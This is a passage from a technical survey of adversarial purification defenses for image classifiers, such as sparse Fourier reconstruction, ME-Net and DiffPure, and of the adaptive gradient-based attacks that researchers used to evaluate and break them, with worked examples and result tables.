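Both estimates start at zero. In the first step, the average of $y$ is 0.55, so the reconstruction is 0.55 at every pixel. The largest entry of $y$ is the last pixel, with a value of 1, so the estimate of the attacker's change is 1 at that pixel. In the second step, subtracting this change from $y$ leaves $[0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0]$, which has an average of 0.3, so the new reconstruction is 0.3 at every pixel. Subtracting the first reconstruction from $y$ leaves $[-0.15, -0.15, -0.15, 0.45]$, so the new estimate of the attacker's change is 0.45 at the last pixel.

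| After step | Reconstructed brightness | Estimated change to the last pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Limit | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The error in the brightness shrinks by a factor of four every two steps. Plain compression would have stopped at 0.55.

### The recovery theorem

Let $\hat x_s$ contain the $s$ largest coefficients of the original image, and let $r$ contain the others, which are small but rarely all zero. Bafna and colleagues prove that after enough steps $T$, the recovered coefficients satisfy

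$$\|\hat x^{(T)}-\hat x_s\|_\infty = O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{k}{n}}\,\|r\|_2\right), \qquad \|\hat x^{(T)}-\hat x_s\|_2 = O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{sk}{n}}\,\|r\|_2\right)$$

where $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant times". The required number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the size of the image and the attack. If the original image really has only $s$ nonzero coefficients, then $r=0$ and the algorithm recovers it exactly in the limit, as in the four-pixel example.

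The theorem assumes that the transform preserves lengths and that no entry of $F$ is larger than a constant times $1/\sqrt n$, so every wave covers much of the image. The attacker may change at most $k$ pixels, by any amount. The proof also needs $sk$ to be at most a constant fraction of $n$, but the printed theorem omits this condition, as Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2019) point out in *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise*. Some limit of this kind is unavoidable. If half the pixels are 0.4 and half are 1, the original could be a gray image with white specks or a white image with gray specks, and no algorithm can tell which.

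Dhaliwal and Hambrook worked out explicit constants. Their version requires

$$\sqrt{27}\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,sk}{n}} < 1$$

where $c/n$ is the largest squared entry of $F$. On MNIST, $n=784$ and $c$ is at least 1, so $sk$ must be less than about 29. With the 40 coefficients that Bafna and colleagues used, these constants don't allow even one changed pixel.

A second version allows $sk$ to be about 3.4 times as large, but it adds more than twice the attack's L2 length to the possible error. An uncleaned attacked image differs from the original by only the attack's L2 length, so this version can't show that cleaning helps.

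### Results against attacks that ignored the reconstruction

Bafna and colleagues tested the purifier on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. They ran JSMA and CW-L0 with randomly chosen target classes on a network trained on compressed images, then reconstructed the attacked images and classified them again. The attacks were not designed to survive the reconstruction. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after reconstruction.

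| Attack | MNIST, before | MNIST, after | Fashion-MNIST, before | Fashion-MNIST, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA, 10 pixels | 83.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 | 86.9 |
| JSMA, 25 pixels | 48.7 | 88.5 | 32.2 | 84.9 |
| JSMA, 55 pixels | 31.1 | 77.7 | 16.5 | 80.2 |
| CW-L0 | 0.0 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 85.7 |

Without an attack, accuracy was about 99% on MNIST and 88% on Fashion-MNIST, so the reconstruction recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to CW-L0 on Fashion-MNIST.

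Two other features of the evaluation favor the defense. In the CW-L0 test, Bafna and colleagues told the algorithm how many pixels the attack had changed in each image, which a real defender would not know. They also report clean-image results only for a budget of zero, where the algorithm has no pixels to remove. With a budget of 30, it would treat 30 pixels of every clean image as altered, and the paper doesn't show how that affects accuracy.

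Dhaliwal and Hambrook also tested the same algorithm on color images. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 8.7% to 83.0% under CW-L0 and from 2.7% to 63.2% under JSMA, compared with 84.9% on clean images. They acknowledge that these attacks changed far more pixels than the theorem permits, and suggest that the algorithm may do better on typical images than in the worst case.

Another test stayed within the theorem's limits by enlarging CIFAR-10 images to 125 × 125 pixels and changing one pixel. The attack reduced accuracy from 77.4% to 0%, and the reconstruction restored it to 71.8%. The attacker in this test also ignored the purifier.

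Large photographs are harder to reconstruct because they need more coefficients. For ImageNet, Bafna and colleagues used an existing adversarial patch, a disc that makes classifiers label an image as a toaster. The patch was about 80 pixels wide on a 224 × 224 image and covered roughly 10% of it, which is more than the algorithm can correct. They therefore used the algorithm to locate the patch. It tries each square block, treating the whole block as altered, and chooses the one whose removal leaves the image with the sparsest transform.

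On 700 photographs, the patch reduced a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy from 76.4% to 12.0%, and the reconstruction raised it to 59.7%. The share of images labeled "toaster" fell from 85.7% to 4.7%. This method relies on the damage being in one compact area, and the experiment did not test a patch designed to evade the search.

### Running CW-L0 through the reconstruction

Bafna and colleagues considered an attacker who knows the algorithm. They conceded that adversarial images might exist within the recovery error and that an attacker could try to make the algorithm reconstruct one. But they thought it was unclear how an attacker would do this, because they considered the defense non-differentiable.

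Tramèr and colleagues found that every step of the reconstruction has a usable gradient. The cosine transform is linear. Hard thresholding leaves some entries unchanged and sets the rest to zero, so its derivative is 1 for the entries it keeps and 0 for the others, except where two entries tie for the last place. An attacker can therefore compute the gradient of the whole reconstruction without BPDA. They only had to rewrite the reconstruction in software that calculates derivatives automatically.

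They then ran CW-L0, otherwise unmodified, on the reconstruction and classifier together, with up to 500 optimization steps before each decision about which pixels to freeze. The attack succeeded with a median of 14.8 changed pixels, compared with the 15 they cite for an undefended model.

This attack was sparse, which is the threat model the defense was built for. The adaptive attacks on median filtering and pixel deflection were dense, so they did not show how many pixels an attacker needs to change. Here, changing fewer than 15 pixels was enough to fool the classifier on about half the MNIST images. In the earlier non-adaptive JSMA test, accuracy was 77.7% with 55 changed pixels.

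The comparison with 15 is approximate. That figure comes from another network, and Carlini and Wagner's mean of 16 pixels was for randomly chosen targets, whereas Tramèr and colleagues accepted any wrong label, which is easier to reach. Without the purifier, the same attack on the same network might have needed fewer than 15 pixels, so the purifier may slightly increase the number needed. However, Tramèr and colleagues used a faster version of the attack that finds larger changes than trying each target class would.

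The four-pixel example suggests why the gradient helps so much. Once the algorithm picks the last pixel as the altered one, it reconstructs the brightness as the average of the other three. The derivative of that brightness is therefore 0 with respect to the last pixel and 1/3 with respect to each of the others. The gradient thus shows which pixels the reconstruction ignores, and CW-L0 freezes those first.

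*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) also tested the defense against PointwiseAttack, another sparse attack, with a budget of 25 pixels. The defended classifier kept 45% accuracy, while an undefended one fell to 0%. With the same budget, CW-L0 would have left accuracy near or below 45%, since it had already succeeded on about half the images with 15 pixels. The 45% therefore probably reflects a weaker attack, though it is also consistent with the purifier making sparse attacks somewhat harder.

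Bafna and colleagues suggested starting the algorithm from random estimates instead of zeros, so that an attacker couldn't predict the exact reconstruction, but they didn't do this in their experiments. In the four-pixel example, every start that leads the algorithm to identify the last pixel as corrupted ends at the same brightness, so random starts wouldn't change the result. Where different starts do lead to different reconstructions, an attacker could average over them with EOT.

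### How many pixels change a digit

Tramèr and colleagues doubted the claim for attacks that change 55 pixels before they ran any attack, because changing about 25 pixels can turn one MNIST digit into another. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed this in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019). For each digit, they searched for the most similar training image of a different class, allowing small rotations, shifts and resizing. They then copied only the clusters of pixels that seemed to matter. For example, removing part of an 8 can leave a 3.

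The procedure changed a median of 25 pixels. Jacobsen and colleagues showed 100 of the altered images to human evaluators, who gave about half of them a new label. (The number is 48 in the paper's text and 55 in its table.) A classifier that keeps the old label on an image they relabeled is wrong, even though a standard robustness test would count it as right.

On the images that people had relabeled, the sparse Fourier defense agreed with the new label only 38% of the time. An undefended network agreed 54% of the time in this study and 80% in the 2020 study, which used a different network. A purifier that removes every 25-pixel change will also remove changes that turn an 8 into a 3.

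This check makes high accuracy at 55 pixels implausible as a measure of real robustness, and a reader can apply it without building an attack. It doesn't prove that the defense is weak against ordinary sparse attacks, which leave the digit recognizable, and about half the images kept their label or left people divided. JSMA's results also cast doubt on the high accuracy. After changing 55 pixels, JSMA still left the undefended MNIST classifier with 31.1% accuracy, while CW-L0 reduced it to zero.

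### From a recovered image to a label

Bafna and colleagues describe a successful defense against "worst-case" L0 adversaries in the conference record of their paper. The abstract in the paper itself has "well known" instead, which fits the experiments better. The theorem covers the worst case, but only for the error in the recovered coefficients, and it doesn't involve the classifier.

To get from one to the other, let $d(x)$ be the smallest L2 change that alters the classifier's label on the compressed original. The transform preserves lengths, so an error in the coefficients has the same length in pixels. The label is safe if

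$$C\sqrt{\frac{sk}{n}}\;\|r\|_2 < d(x)$$

where $C$ is the constant hidden in the theorem. The theorem bounds the left side but provides no lower bound on $d(x)$, which for ordinary networks is small.

Dhaliwal and Hambrook compared the guaranteed limit on recovery error with the actual error on 500 MNIST images. They kept four coefficients and changed up to three random pixels, so that their version of the theorem applied. The average error was 0.19, but the average limit was about 10.2. In the same paper, a dense Carlini–Wagner attack with an average L2 length of 1.35 reduced MNIST accuracy to 0.9%, so the limit is more than seven times the length of a change that fools a classifier. On CIFAR-10, the limit was about 17.6 and the attack's average length was only 0.12.

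The measured errors were far below the limits, but they came from random changes, whereas an attacker looks for changes that cause harmful errors. On CIFAR-10, even the average measured error, 0.27, was larger than the dense attack.

*Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images* (2021) has a similar theorem for dense perturbations. If no pixel changes by more than $\eta$, the L2 recovery error is at most a term for the small coefficients plus a constant times $\sqrt n\,\eta$, where $\sqrt n$ is 28 for an MNIST-sized image. This again limits the distance to the original but doesn't show that the classifier's label stays the same within that distance, which a certificate would have to do.

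A small example shows how an attacker can use the remaining error. An image has four pixels, $[0.25, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6]$, again with $s=k=1$, and a classifier labels its reconstruction "day" if the brightness is above 0.3 and "night" otherwise. Four pixels are too few for the theorem's guarantee, but the algorithm works the same way. Without an attack, it treats the last pixel as noise because it stands out most. The reconstructed brightness is the average of the other three pixels, 0.35, so the classifier labels the image "day".

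Now the attacker darkens the second pixel from 0.4 to 0.1. The last pixel still stands out more, so the algorithm uses its one correction on that unaltered pixel and leaves the altered one in place. The reconstructed brightness falls to 0.25, and the label changes to "night".

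## Random pixel removal followed by reconstruction

An attacker can beat the sparse Fourier defense partly because it always reconstructs a given image the same way. Two other purifiers delete random pixels from an image and rebuild it from the rest. Total variation minimization finds a smooth image that fits the remaining pixels, while ME-Net finds one whose rows and columns have a simple structure.

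### What random deletion does to a sparse attack

Suppose an attacker has altered $k$ pixels and the purifier deletes each pixel independently with probability $q$. The number $S$ of altered pixels that remain satisfies

$$\mathbb E[S]=(1-q)\,k, \qquad \Pr(S=0)=q^k$$

If an attacker alters ten pixels and the defense deletes each pixel with probability one half, five altered pixels remain on average. All ten are deleted in about 0.1% of draws, and at least three remain in 94.5%. The attacker can compensate for deletion by altering more pixels. If any five remaining altered pixels are enough to fool the classifier, altering ten succeeds in 62% of draws and altering 14 succeeds in 91%.

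Both published defenses make a separate random choice for each color channel, so they completely remove even fewer altered pixels. A pixel with three altered channel values loses all of them with probability 1/8. With ten such pixels, every altered value is removed in only about one in a billion draws, and on average 8.75 of the pixels keep at least one.

A dense attack on a CIFAR-10 image can change all 3,072 channel values. Deleting each with probability one half leaves an average of 1,536, with a standard deviation of about 28, so the attack has almost the same strength in every draw. If a sparse attack alters ten pixels, an average of five remain, with a standard deviation of 1.6, so its strength varies more between draws. In both cases deletion weakens the attack without removing it, and the remaining effect depends on the reconstruction.

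### Total variation minimization

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, rebuild the image by solving

$$\min_z\; \|m\odot(z-x)\|_2+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $z$ is the rebuilt image, and $m$ is 1 for kept values and 0 for deleted ones. The total variation $\mathrm{TV}(z)$ sums the lengths of the differences between adjacent rows and between adjacent columns. The first term keeps $z$ close to the kept values, and the second penalizes roughness. Deleted values appear only in the second term, so minimizing the sum fills them in to match their neighbors. Guo and colleagues deleted half the values and set $\lambda=0.03$.

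They expected this to remove adversarial changes because those tend to be small and localized. Sparse changes are localized but not small. In a flat image with one bright speck that stands out by $h$ and was not deleted, erasing the speck adds $h$ to the first term. Keeping it adds four differences of size $h$ to the total variation, but these contribute only $4\times0.03\times h=0.12h$, so the speck stays. The balance is different in a textured photograph, where the first term pools the errors from the whole image.

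Guo and colleagues tested the purifier on ImageNet with a network they had retrained on purified images. They attacked this network without the purifier, using four dense attacks. After purification, accuracy on the attacked images was between 31% and 48%, compared with 66% on clean ones. They thought median filtering was probably weak because an attacker can follow the gradient through it. They believed a strong purifier should be random and have no usable gradient, like theirs.

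Athalye and colleagues combined BPDA, to get past the minimization, with EOT, to average over the random deletions. Against the strongest of the purifiers from the same paper, they made the classifier give every image a randomly chosen wrong label, which reduced accuracy to 0%. The attack was dense, but its size is unclear because their text gives a root-mean-square change of 0.05 and their table gives 0.005.

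Averaging may not have been necessary. In *ME-Net*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) retested total variation minimization on CIFAR-10 with BPDA, allowing every pixel to change by up to 8/255. Accuracy was 14.7% after seven attack steps and 0.4% after 100.

### ME-Net

Yang and colleagues treat an image as a matrix of numbers and assume that it has low rank, meaning that a few basic patterns of rows and columns account for most of it. In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row. If the first row is [0.2, 0.4] and the second is [0.3, ?], the missing value must be 0.6. But if an attacker has raised the 0.4 to 0.6 and that value is not deleted, the reconstruction fills the gap with 0.9, so one altered value produces two wrong ones. In a real image, the many other values reduce this error.

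Real images have only approximately low rank. Yang and colleagues found that for about 90% of CIFAR-10 images, fewer than five of a possible 32 patterns capture 90% of the image's energy (the sum of its squared values). They tried several reconstruction methods. Nuclear norm minimization finds the matrix with the smallest total pattern strength that fits the remaining values. A faster method, universal singular value thresholding (USVT), sets the deleted values to zero, splits the result into patterns and discards the weak ones.

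Training used ten masked and rebuilt copies of each image, with different deletion rates. At test time, the system uses one random mask at the average rate. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent for three ranges of deletion rates. Both attacks are dense, with a limit of 8/255. The non-adaptive attack ran for 40 steps on the trained network without the purifier.

| Values kept | Clean accuracy | Non-adaptive attack | BPDA, 40 steps | BPDA, 100 steps |
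|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 94.9 | 82.9 | 26.8 | 23.5 |
| 60–80% | 92.1 | 79.6 | 37.8 | 35.1 |
| 40–60% | 89.2 | 76.4 | 45.5 | 41.6 |

The ranking of the settings reverses when the attacker takes the purifier into account. The version that deletes the fewest pixels then drops from best to worst.

After 1,000 BPDA steps, the best version of ME-Net had 40.8% accuracy. Yang and colleagues also combined ME-Net with adversarial training, which raised accuracy to 52.8%, compared with 45.0% for adversarial training alone.

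Tramèr and colleagues designed two further attacks for ME-Net. One computed a perturbation for the rebuilt image and applied it to the original, and the other restricted the gradient to the image's main patterns. Neither did better than ordinary BPDA, which they took as a sign that the attacks did not suit the defense.

### Averaging over masks

The BPDA attack used a new random mask at each step, so each gradient reflected one draw. Tramèr and colleagues changed this by averaging the gradient over 40 masks at every step. They attacked the USVT version on CIFAR-10, again with a dense limit of 8/255, and obtained these accuracies:

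| Attack | ME-Net | ME-Net with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA, one mask per step | 35% | 50% |
| BPDA, average of 40 masks per step | 15% | 32% |

The same averaging attack reduced a version with nuclear norm minimization to 13%.

Tramèr and colleagues also checked whether the identity function was a good stand-in for the purifier. On CIFAR-10, USVT's output was roughly the same as the masked image, not the original. They therefore tried using the exact gradient of the masking step and BPDA only for the reconstruction, but this worked slightly worse. If USVT returns almost the same image it receives, it probably also leaves in place most of the pixels that a sparse attack altered and the masking missed.

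Yang and colleagues had tried to account for randomness by restarting the attack from different random points. Increasing the number of restarts from 10 to 50 reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained ME-Net only from 48.7% to 44.8%. Some of that drop may have come from unlucky masks, because Yang and colleagues counted an image as correct only if the classifier was right after every restart. Tramèr and colleagues found that a bad mask alone can cause an error.

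A simple model shows why restarts do not replace averaging. At each step, PGD moves every channel value up or down by a fixed amount, according to the sign of its gradient. Suppose the gradient for one value averages +1 over all masks, but varies from mask to mask with a standard deviation of 5. A single mask then gives the right sign only 58% of the time. With steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255, the value drifts back and forth, averaging only 47% of the way to the limit in the right direction.

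Restarting the attack repeats this process with equally poor gradients. One value may do better on the next run, but across 3,072 values the gains and losses nearly cancel out, so each run produces a similarly weak attack. Averaging the gradient over 40 masks reduces its standard deviation to 0.8 and gives the right sign 90% of the time. Values then move, on average, 97% of the way to the limit.

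### Adversarial training and the bare classifier

The 32% for the adversarially trained ME-Net is lower than the 40% or more that the same kind of network reaches with adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues think the attack used during training was too weak. Both kinds of training use seven PGD steps, but ordinary adversarial training uses exact gradients, while ME-Net's training approximated them with BPDA, using one random mask per step. The network therefore learned to resist images that were far from the worst possible ones.

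Athalye and colleagues had found the same thing with thermometer encoding, a defense that turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. Its designers trained a network on adversarial images from their own attack and reported 80% accuracy under that attack. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training.

The version of ME-Net without adversarial training still had 15% accuracy, so Tramèr and colleagues attacked its classifier without the purifier. They could not get accuracy below 10%, although an ordinary network falls to 0% under such attacks. Training on masked and rebuilt images had apparently made the classifier itself slightly more robust, as Yang and colleagues had hoped, so much of the 15% probably comes from training rather than from deleting pixels at test time. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether a stronger attack could eliminate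 the remaining accuracy.

Neither team tested a sparse attack on ME-Net.

### When averaging is necessary

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) used dense attacks to examine random preprocessing more generally. They first tested whether attackers need EOT by repeating several published attacks without it.

One defense classifies 30 random crops of an image and takes a vote. The original attack on it averaged gradients over 30 crops at each of 1,000 steps and always succeeded. With one crop per step and a learning rate a hundred times smaller, the attack succeeded on 99.0% of images. An attack on random resizing and padding succeeded every time with 200 steps and no averaging. The main text of *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* lists the cropping result under Guo and colleagues, who had also studied cropping,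 but the appendix makes clear that the result does not concern total variation minimization.

Small steps work because they let the attack average over time. In the model above, suppose the attacker still uses one mask per step but reduces the step from 2/255 to 0.1/255. Each wrong sign moves the value very little, so the slight majority of right signs determines where it ends up. Starting from the original image, the value again gets 97% of the way to the limit on average, but only after about 1,000 steps.

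Averaging gradients over several random draws at each step helps an attack when the defense is random enough. Gao and colleagues added strong Gaussian noise to ImageNet photographs and tried to make the classifier return a chosen wrong label. They compared two attacks that each used 1,000 gradients per image. The attack that took 100 steps and averaged ten gradients at each step succeeded on 40.3% of images, while the one that took 1,000 steps with one gradient each succeeded on 34.8%.

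ME-Net may belong in this group, but the evidence is incomplete. Because Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 40 masks, their attack also used 40 times as many gradients as the one they compared it with. Yang and colleagues had used 1,000 steps without much success, but their smallest step size was 2/255. Smaller steps had made their attacks stronger, so a single-mask attack with even smaller steps might have done better.

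Later studies also differ on how much averaging helps. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), EOT was no stronger than ordinary PGD against a defense with random features. Averaging helped much more against the defense in *DRIFT* (2025), where going from 5 to 20 draws per step lowered accuracy by about 6 points at a dense perturbation limit of 1/255 and by about 19 points at limits from 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 to 20 draws still lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, so 20 draws may not have been enough.

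*Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test should target the classifier's average output over many random draws, and that an attacker should not claim success before using enough draws to estimate that average accurately. Evaluations typically used only 10 to 30 draws.

Averaging also has a limit because, as *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out, the purifier makes new random choices after the attacker has finished. EOT finds a perturbation that works for typical draws, which may differ from the best perturbation for the draw the system actually uses. In tests on diffusion-based purifiers, perturbations computed for different random draws had an average correlation of only 0.08.

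### Robustness that comes from errors

Gao and colleagues also give a reason to doubt random preprocessing that doesn't depend on any particular attack. A random purifier makes images harder to classify, so designers usually retrain the classifier on purified images. The better this works, the closer the classifier comes to giving the same label with and without the purifier:

$$f(p_r(x)) = f(x) \quad\text{for every image } x \text{ and random choice } r$$

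If this holds exactly, including for attacked images, the purifier never changes a label and so cannot correct any error, whether the attack is sparse or dense.

They illustrate the trade-off with a classifier that sorts single numbers into two equally common classes. The classes have means of −1 and +1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The classifier uses the number's sign, and the attacker can shift the number by 1 in either direction. The purifier adds a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Retraining moves the classifier's boundary from 0 to 1 to account for the added mean.

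Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of originally correct answers that stay correct under attack. The last column is this share multiplied by the clean accuracy, which gives the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack.

| System | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
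| Purifier, no retraining | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Purifier, retrained classifier | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Purifier, retrained classifier, vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Without retraining, the purifier leaves accuracy under attack unchanged. The classifier appears more robust only because the purifier makes it wrong on more inputs before the attack, and the robustness measure excludes those inputs. Retraining and voting restore the clean accuracy, and the apparent gain disappears. The exact tie at 50% depends on the attack's strength. If the attacker can shift the number by only 0.5, adding the purifier and retraining lowers accuracy under attack from 69% to 64%. With a shift of 2, it raises accuracy from 16% to 24%.

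The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise. At one noise level, an ordinary classifier had 14.7% accuracy on clean images, and a dense targeted attack succeeded 1.1% of the time. Training on noisy images raised clean accuracy to 77.9% and the attack's success rate to 29.5%. The ordinary classifier had resisted the attack mainly because its output hardly depended on the image.

In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), a summary of this work, Gao and colleagues say they found no evidence that random preprocessing works against an attacker with full knowledge of the system. They say it can hinder an attacker who can only submit a limited number of images and observe the output. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) supports the second claim for noise added inside the network.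 Averaging 5 or 10 outputs per query made the attacks more effective, even with the same total number of queries, but the noise still gave some protection.

A purifier can avoid this trade-off only by changing the labels of attacked images while leaving those of ordinary images unchanged, which Gao and colleagues recommend for future defenses. Random deletion does this when it removes every altered pixel and the classifier can still recognize the object. If an attack alters ten pixels, the purifier would have to delete about 93% of the image for an even chance of removing them all. Certified defenses use such high deletion rates and take a vote over the classifier's predictions from many random deletions.

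## Learned denoisers and diffusion models

Total variation minimization fills gaps by assuming that neighboring pixels are similar, and ME-Net does so by assuming that the image has a simple structure. A denoising network instead learns from examples what images look like, so it can restore details that can't be predicted from either assumption. Much recent work on purifiers uses diffusion models, the type of network used in many image generators.

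### The guided denoiser

In 2018, Fangzhou Liao and colleagues proposed the High-level Representation Guided Denoiser (HGD), a neural network that cleans an image before an ordinary classifier labels it. Training adjusts the denoiser to reduce the difference between the classifier's internal responses to the cleaned image and to the original, unattacked image. This penalizes small leftover changes that the classifier would amplify. Liao and colleagues tested HGD on attacks designed without taking the denoiser into account, and acknowledged that these were "oblivious" attacks in Carlini and Wagner's terminology.

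HGD is deterministic and differentiable, so an attacker who knows the defense can treat the denoiser and classifier as one network and needs neither BPDA nor EOT. Athalye and Carlini did this on ImageNet with unmodified PGD, in the same note as their attack on pixel deflection. Changing each pixel value by at most 4/255, they reduced accuracy to 0% and made the classifier output their chosen wrong label for every image. Both this attack and the one on pixel deflection were dense.

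### How DiffPure cleans an image

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with an existing diffusion model. DiffPure doesn't require retraining the classifier.

1. Add random noise up to a chosen time $t^*$ between 0 and 1. With pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, the attacked image $x_a$ becomes

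$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\epsilon, \qquad \alpha(t)=e^{-\int_0^t\beta(s)\,ds}$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\beta(s)$ sets how fast the noise grows.

2. Remove the noise in many small steps. At each step, the network estimates which direction makes the noisy image more probable, moves the image slightly that way and adds a little fresh noise.
3. Classify the result.

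The noise must be strong enough to remove the attack without destroying the object in the image. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of attacked and ordinary images never become easier to tell apart as noise increases. The theorem doesn't show that any particular noise level $t^*$ is enough to remove the attack.

They also prove an upper bound on the distance between the cleaned image and the original. The bound is the length of the attack plus two terms that grow with $t^*$, so, like Dhaliwal and Hambrook's second bound for the sparse Fourier defense, it can't show that cleaning helps. On CIFAR-10 with $t^*=0.1$, one of the two terms is at least 26.7, while a dense change of 8/255 in every value has a length of 3.5.

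### How a changed pixel compares with the noise

The usual setting against dense attacks on CIFAR-10 is $t^*=0.1$. With the standard schedule, $\beta(s)=0.1+19.9s$, this gives $\alpha=0.896$ and noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. On the scale from −1 to 1, a dense change of 8/255 becomes 0.063, and flipping a value from black to white changes it by 2. The table compares both changes with the noise at three diffusion times.

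| Time $t^*$ | Contrast kept | Noise | Dense change, in noise standard deviations | Flipped value, in noise standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.32 | 0.18 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | 63% | 0.78 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| 0.69 | 9% | 1.00 | 0.006 | 0.18 |

At $t^*=0.1$, the noise easily hides a dense change in any single value, but it doesn't hide a flipped value. Noise alone would produce a value that extreme in only about one CIFAR-10 image in 80,000. To hide the flipped value equally well, the defender would have to keep adding noise until $t^*=0.69$, where only 9% of the image's contrast remains.

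The difference is smaller when measured over the whole image. The dense change to all 3,072 values has almost the same L2 length as flipping one pixel in all three channels, so someone who knew the attacker's exact pattern could detect either one in the noise about equally well. A denoiser doesn't know the pattern, and it can more easily remove a faint change spread across the image than a single flipped pixel.

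The denoising step might still remove the speck, depending on how common such specks are in natural images. An ideal denoiser would weigh whether the noise was extreme at that point or the image really contains a bright speck. If one channel value is flipped, the noisy image is about 30 million times more likely if the speck is real, so the ideal denoiser would mostly remove it only if such specks occurred at that place in fewer than about one natural image in 30 million. If all three channels are flipped, the factor exceeds $10^{22}$, and small highlights are surely common enough for the denoiser to keep the speck.

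Moderate changes are easier to remove. Raising one channel by 0.4 on a 0-to-1 scale moves it by 2.4 noise standard deviations, and the factor is only 16, so an ideal denoiser would probably treat the change as noise. This suggests that diffusion purifiers are weakest against extreme values, the ones AEPecker is designed to repaint. However, a trained network only approximates the ideal denoiser, and an image with many scattered specks is unlike its training data. The network might keep the specks, erase them or turn them into something else, so experiments are still needed.

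### Differentiating through the whole chain

With steps of 0.001, DiffPure runs its network about 100 times to clean a CIFAR-10 image. Each run is differentiable, but computing the gradient through all of them takes too much memory, because standard software stores every intermediate result until the gradient is computed. According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), most earlier purification papers therefore treated BPDA, which doesn't need the purifier's gradient, as the strongest adaptive attack.

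Nie and colleagues computed the gradient with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards instead of storing the intermediate results. DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their adaptive attack, which could change every pixel by up to 8/255. But numerical errors make this gradient approximate, and later attacks reduced accuracy much further. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a successor to DiffPure, compares three accuracy figures for DiffPure in the same setting: 71.29% as reported by Nie and colleagues, 51.13% under the best evaluation method from 2023, and 45.83% under ADBM's own attack.

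*DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, to memory limits, randomness, and gradients that vanish or explode over the long chain of diffusion steps. It processes the chain in segments to save memory, and adds a loss meant to make the intermediate images deviate from their normal path.

An attacker can also compute the exact gradient by checkpointing. The attacker runs the purifier forwards and saves only the image and random noise at each step. On the way back, the attacker recomputes one step at a time and applies the chain rule:

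$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}\cdot\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}$$

Here $L$ is the classifier's loss, and $x_{t-1}$ is the image one denoising step after $x_t$. The graphics processor needs to store the detailed calculations for only one step at a time, but it must run each step twice.

Du, Hill and Cai used this method in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. They tested a DiffPure-style purifier on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaging over 20 random draws at each attack step, and compared their attack with DiffAttack.

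| Purifications averaged | Clean accuracy | Exact gradient | DiffAttack's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.00% | 45.69% | 55.49% |
| 50 | 93.33% | 42.75% | 61.57% |

Averaging helps against the weaker attack but not the stronger one. It usually restores the right label when an attack fools the classifier in a minority of draws, but it makes the error more certain when the attack succeeds in most of them. Another purifier uses an energy model that scores how natural an image looks. The same exact-gradient attack reduced its accuracy from 85.69% to 6.08% with 50 purifications.

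### Finding errors in the attacks

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports errors in earlier programs meant to compute exact gradients. Some rounded the time differently in the backward pass than in the forward pass, so they differentiated a slightly different denoising step. Others omitted part of the gradient in guided purifiers, which compare the image with the original input while denoising it.

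MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, had a reported robust accuracy of 92.67% with one CIFAR-10 classifier. Gradient masking caused by the evaluation software greatly inflated this result. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software doesn't compute by default. With the missing derivatives restored, accuracy fell to 25.78% under a majority vote over 128 purifications.

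Kassis and colleagues also argue that testing a single purification is misleading, because an attacker may be able to submit the same image repeatedly, so they report two measures. Worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets every purified copy right, while majority accuracy uses the most common label across the copies. The table shows both measures before and after AutoAttack with corrected gradients. GDMP is a guided purifier. The perturbation limit was 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with ten purifications per image, and 4/255 on ImageNet, with eight.

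| Purifier and dataset | Worst case, before | Worst case, after | Majority, before | Majority, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 89.06% | 17.19% | 91.02% | 39.45% |
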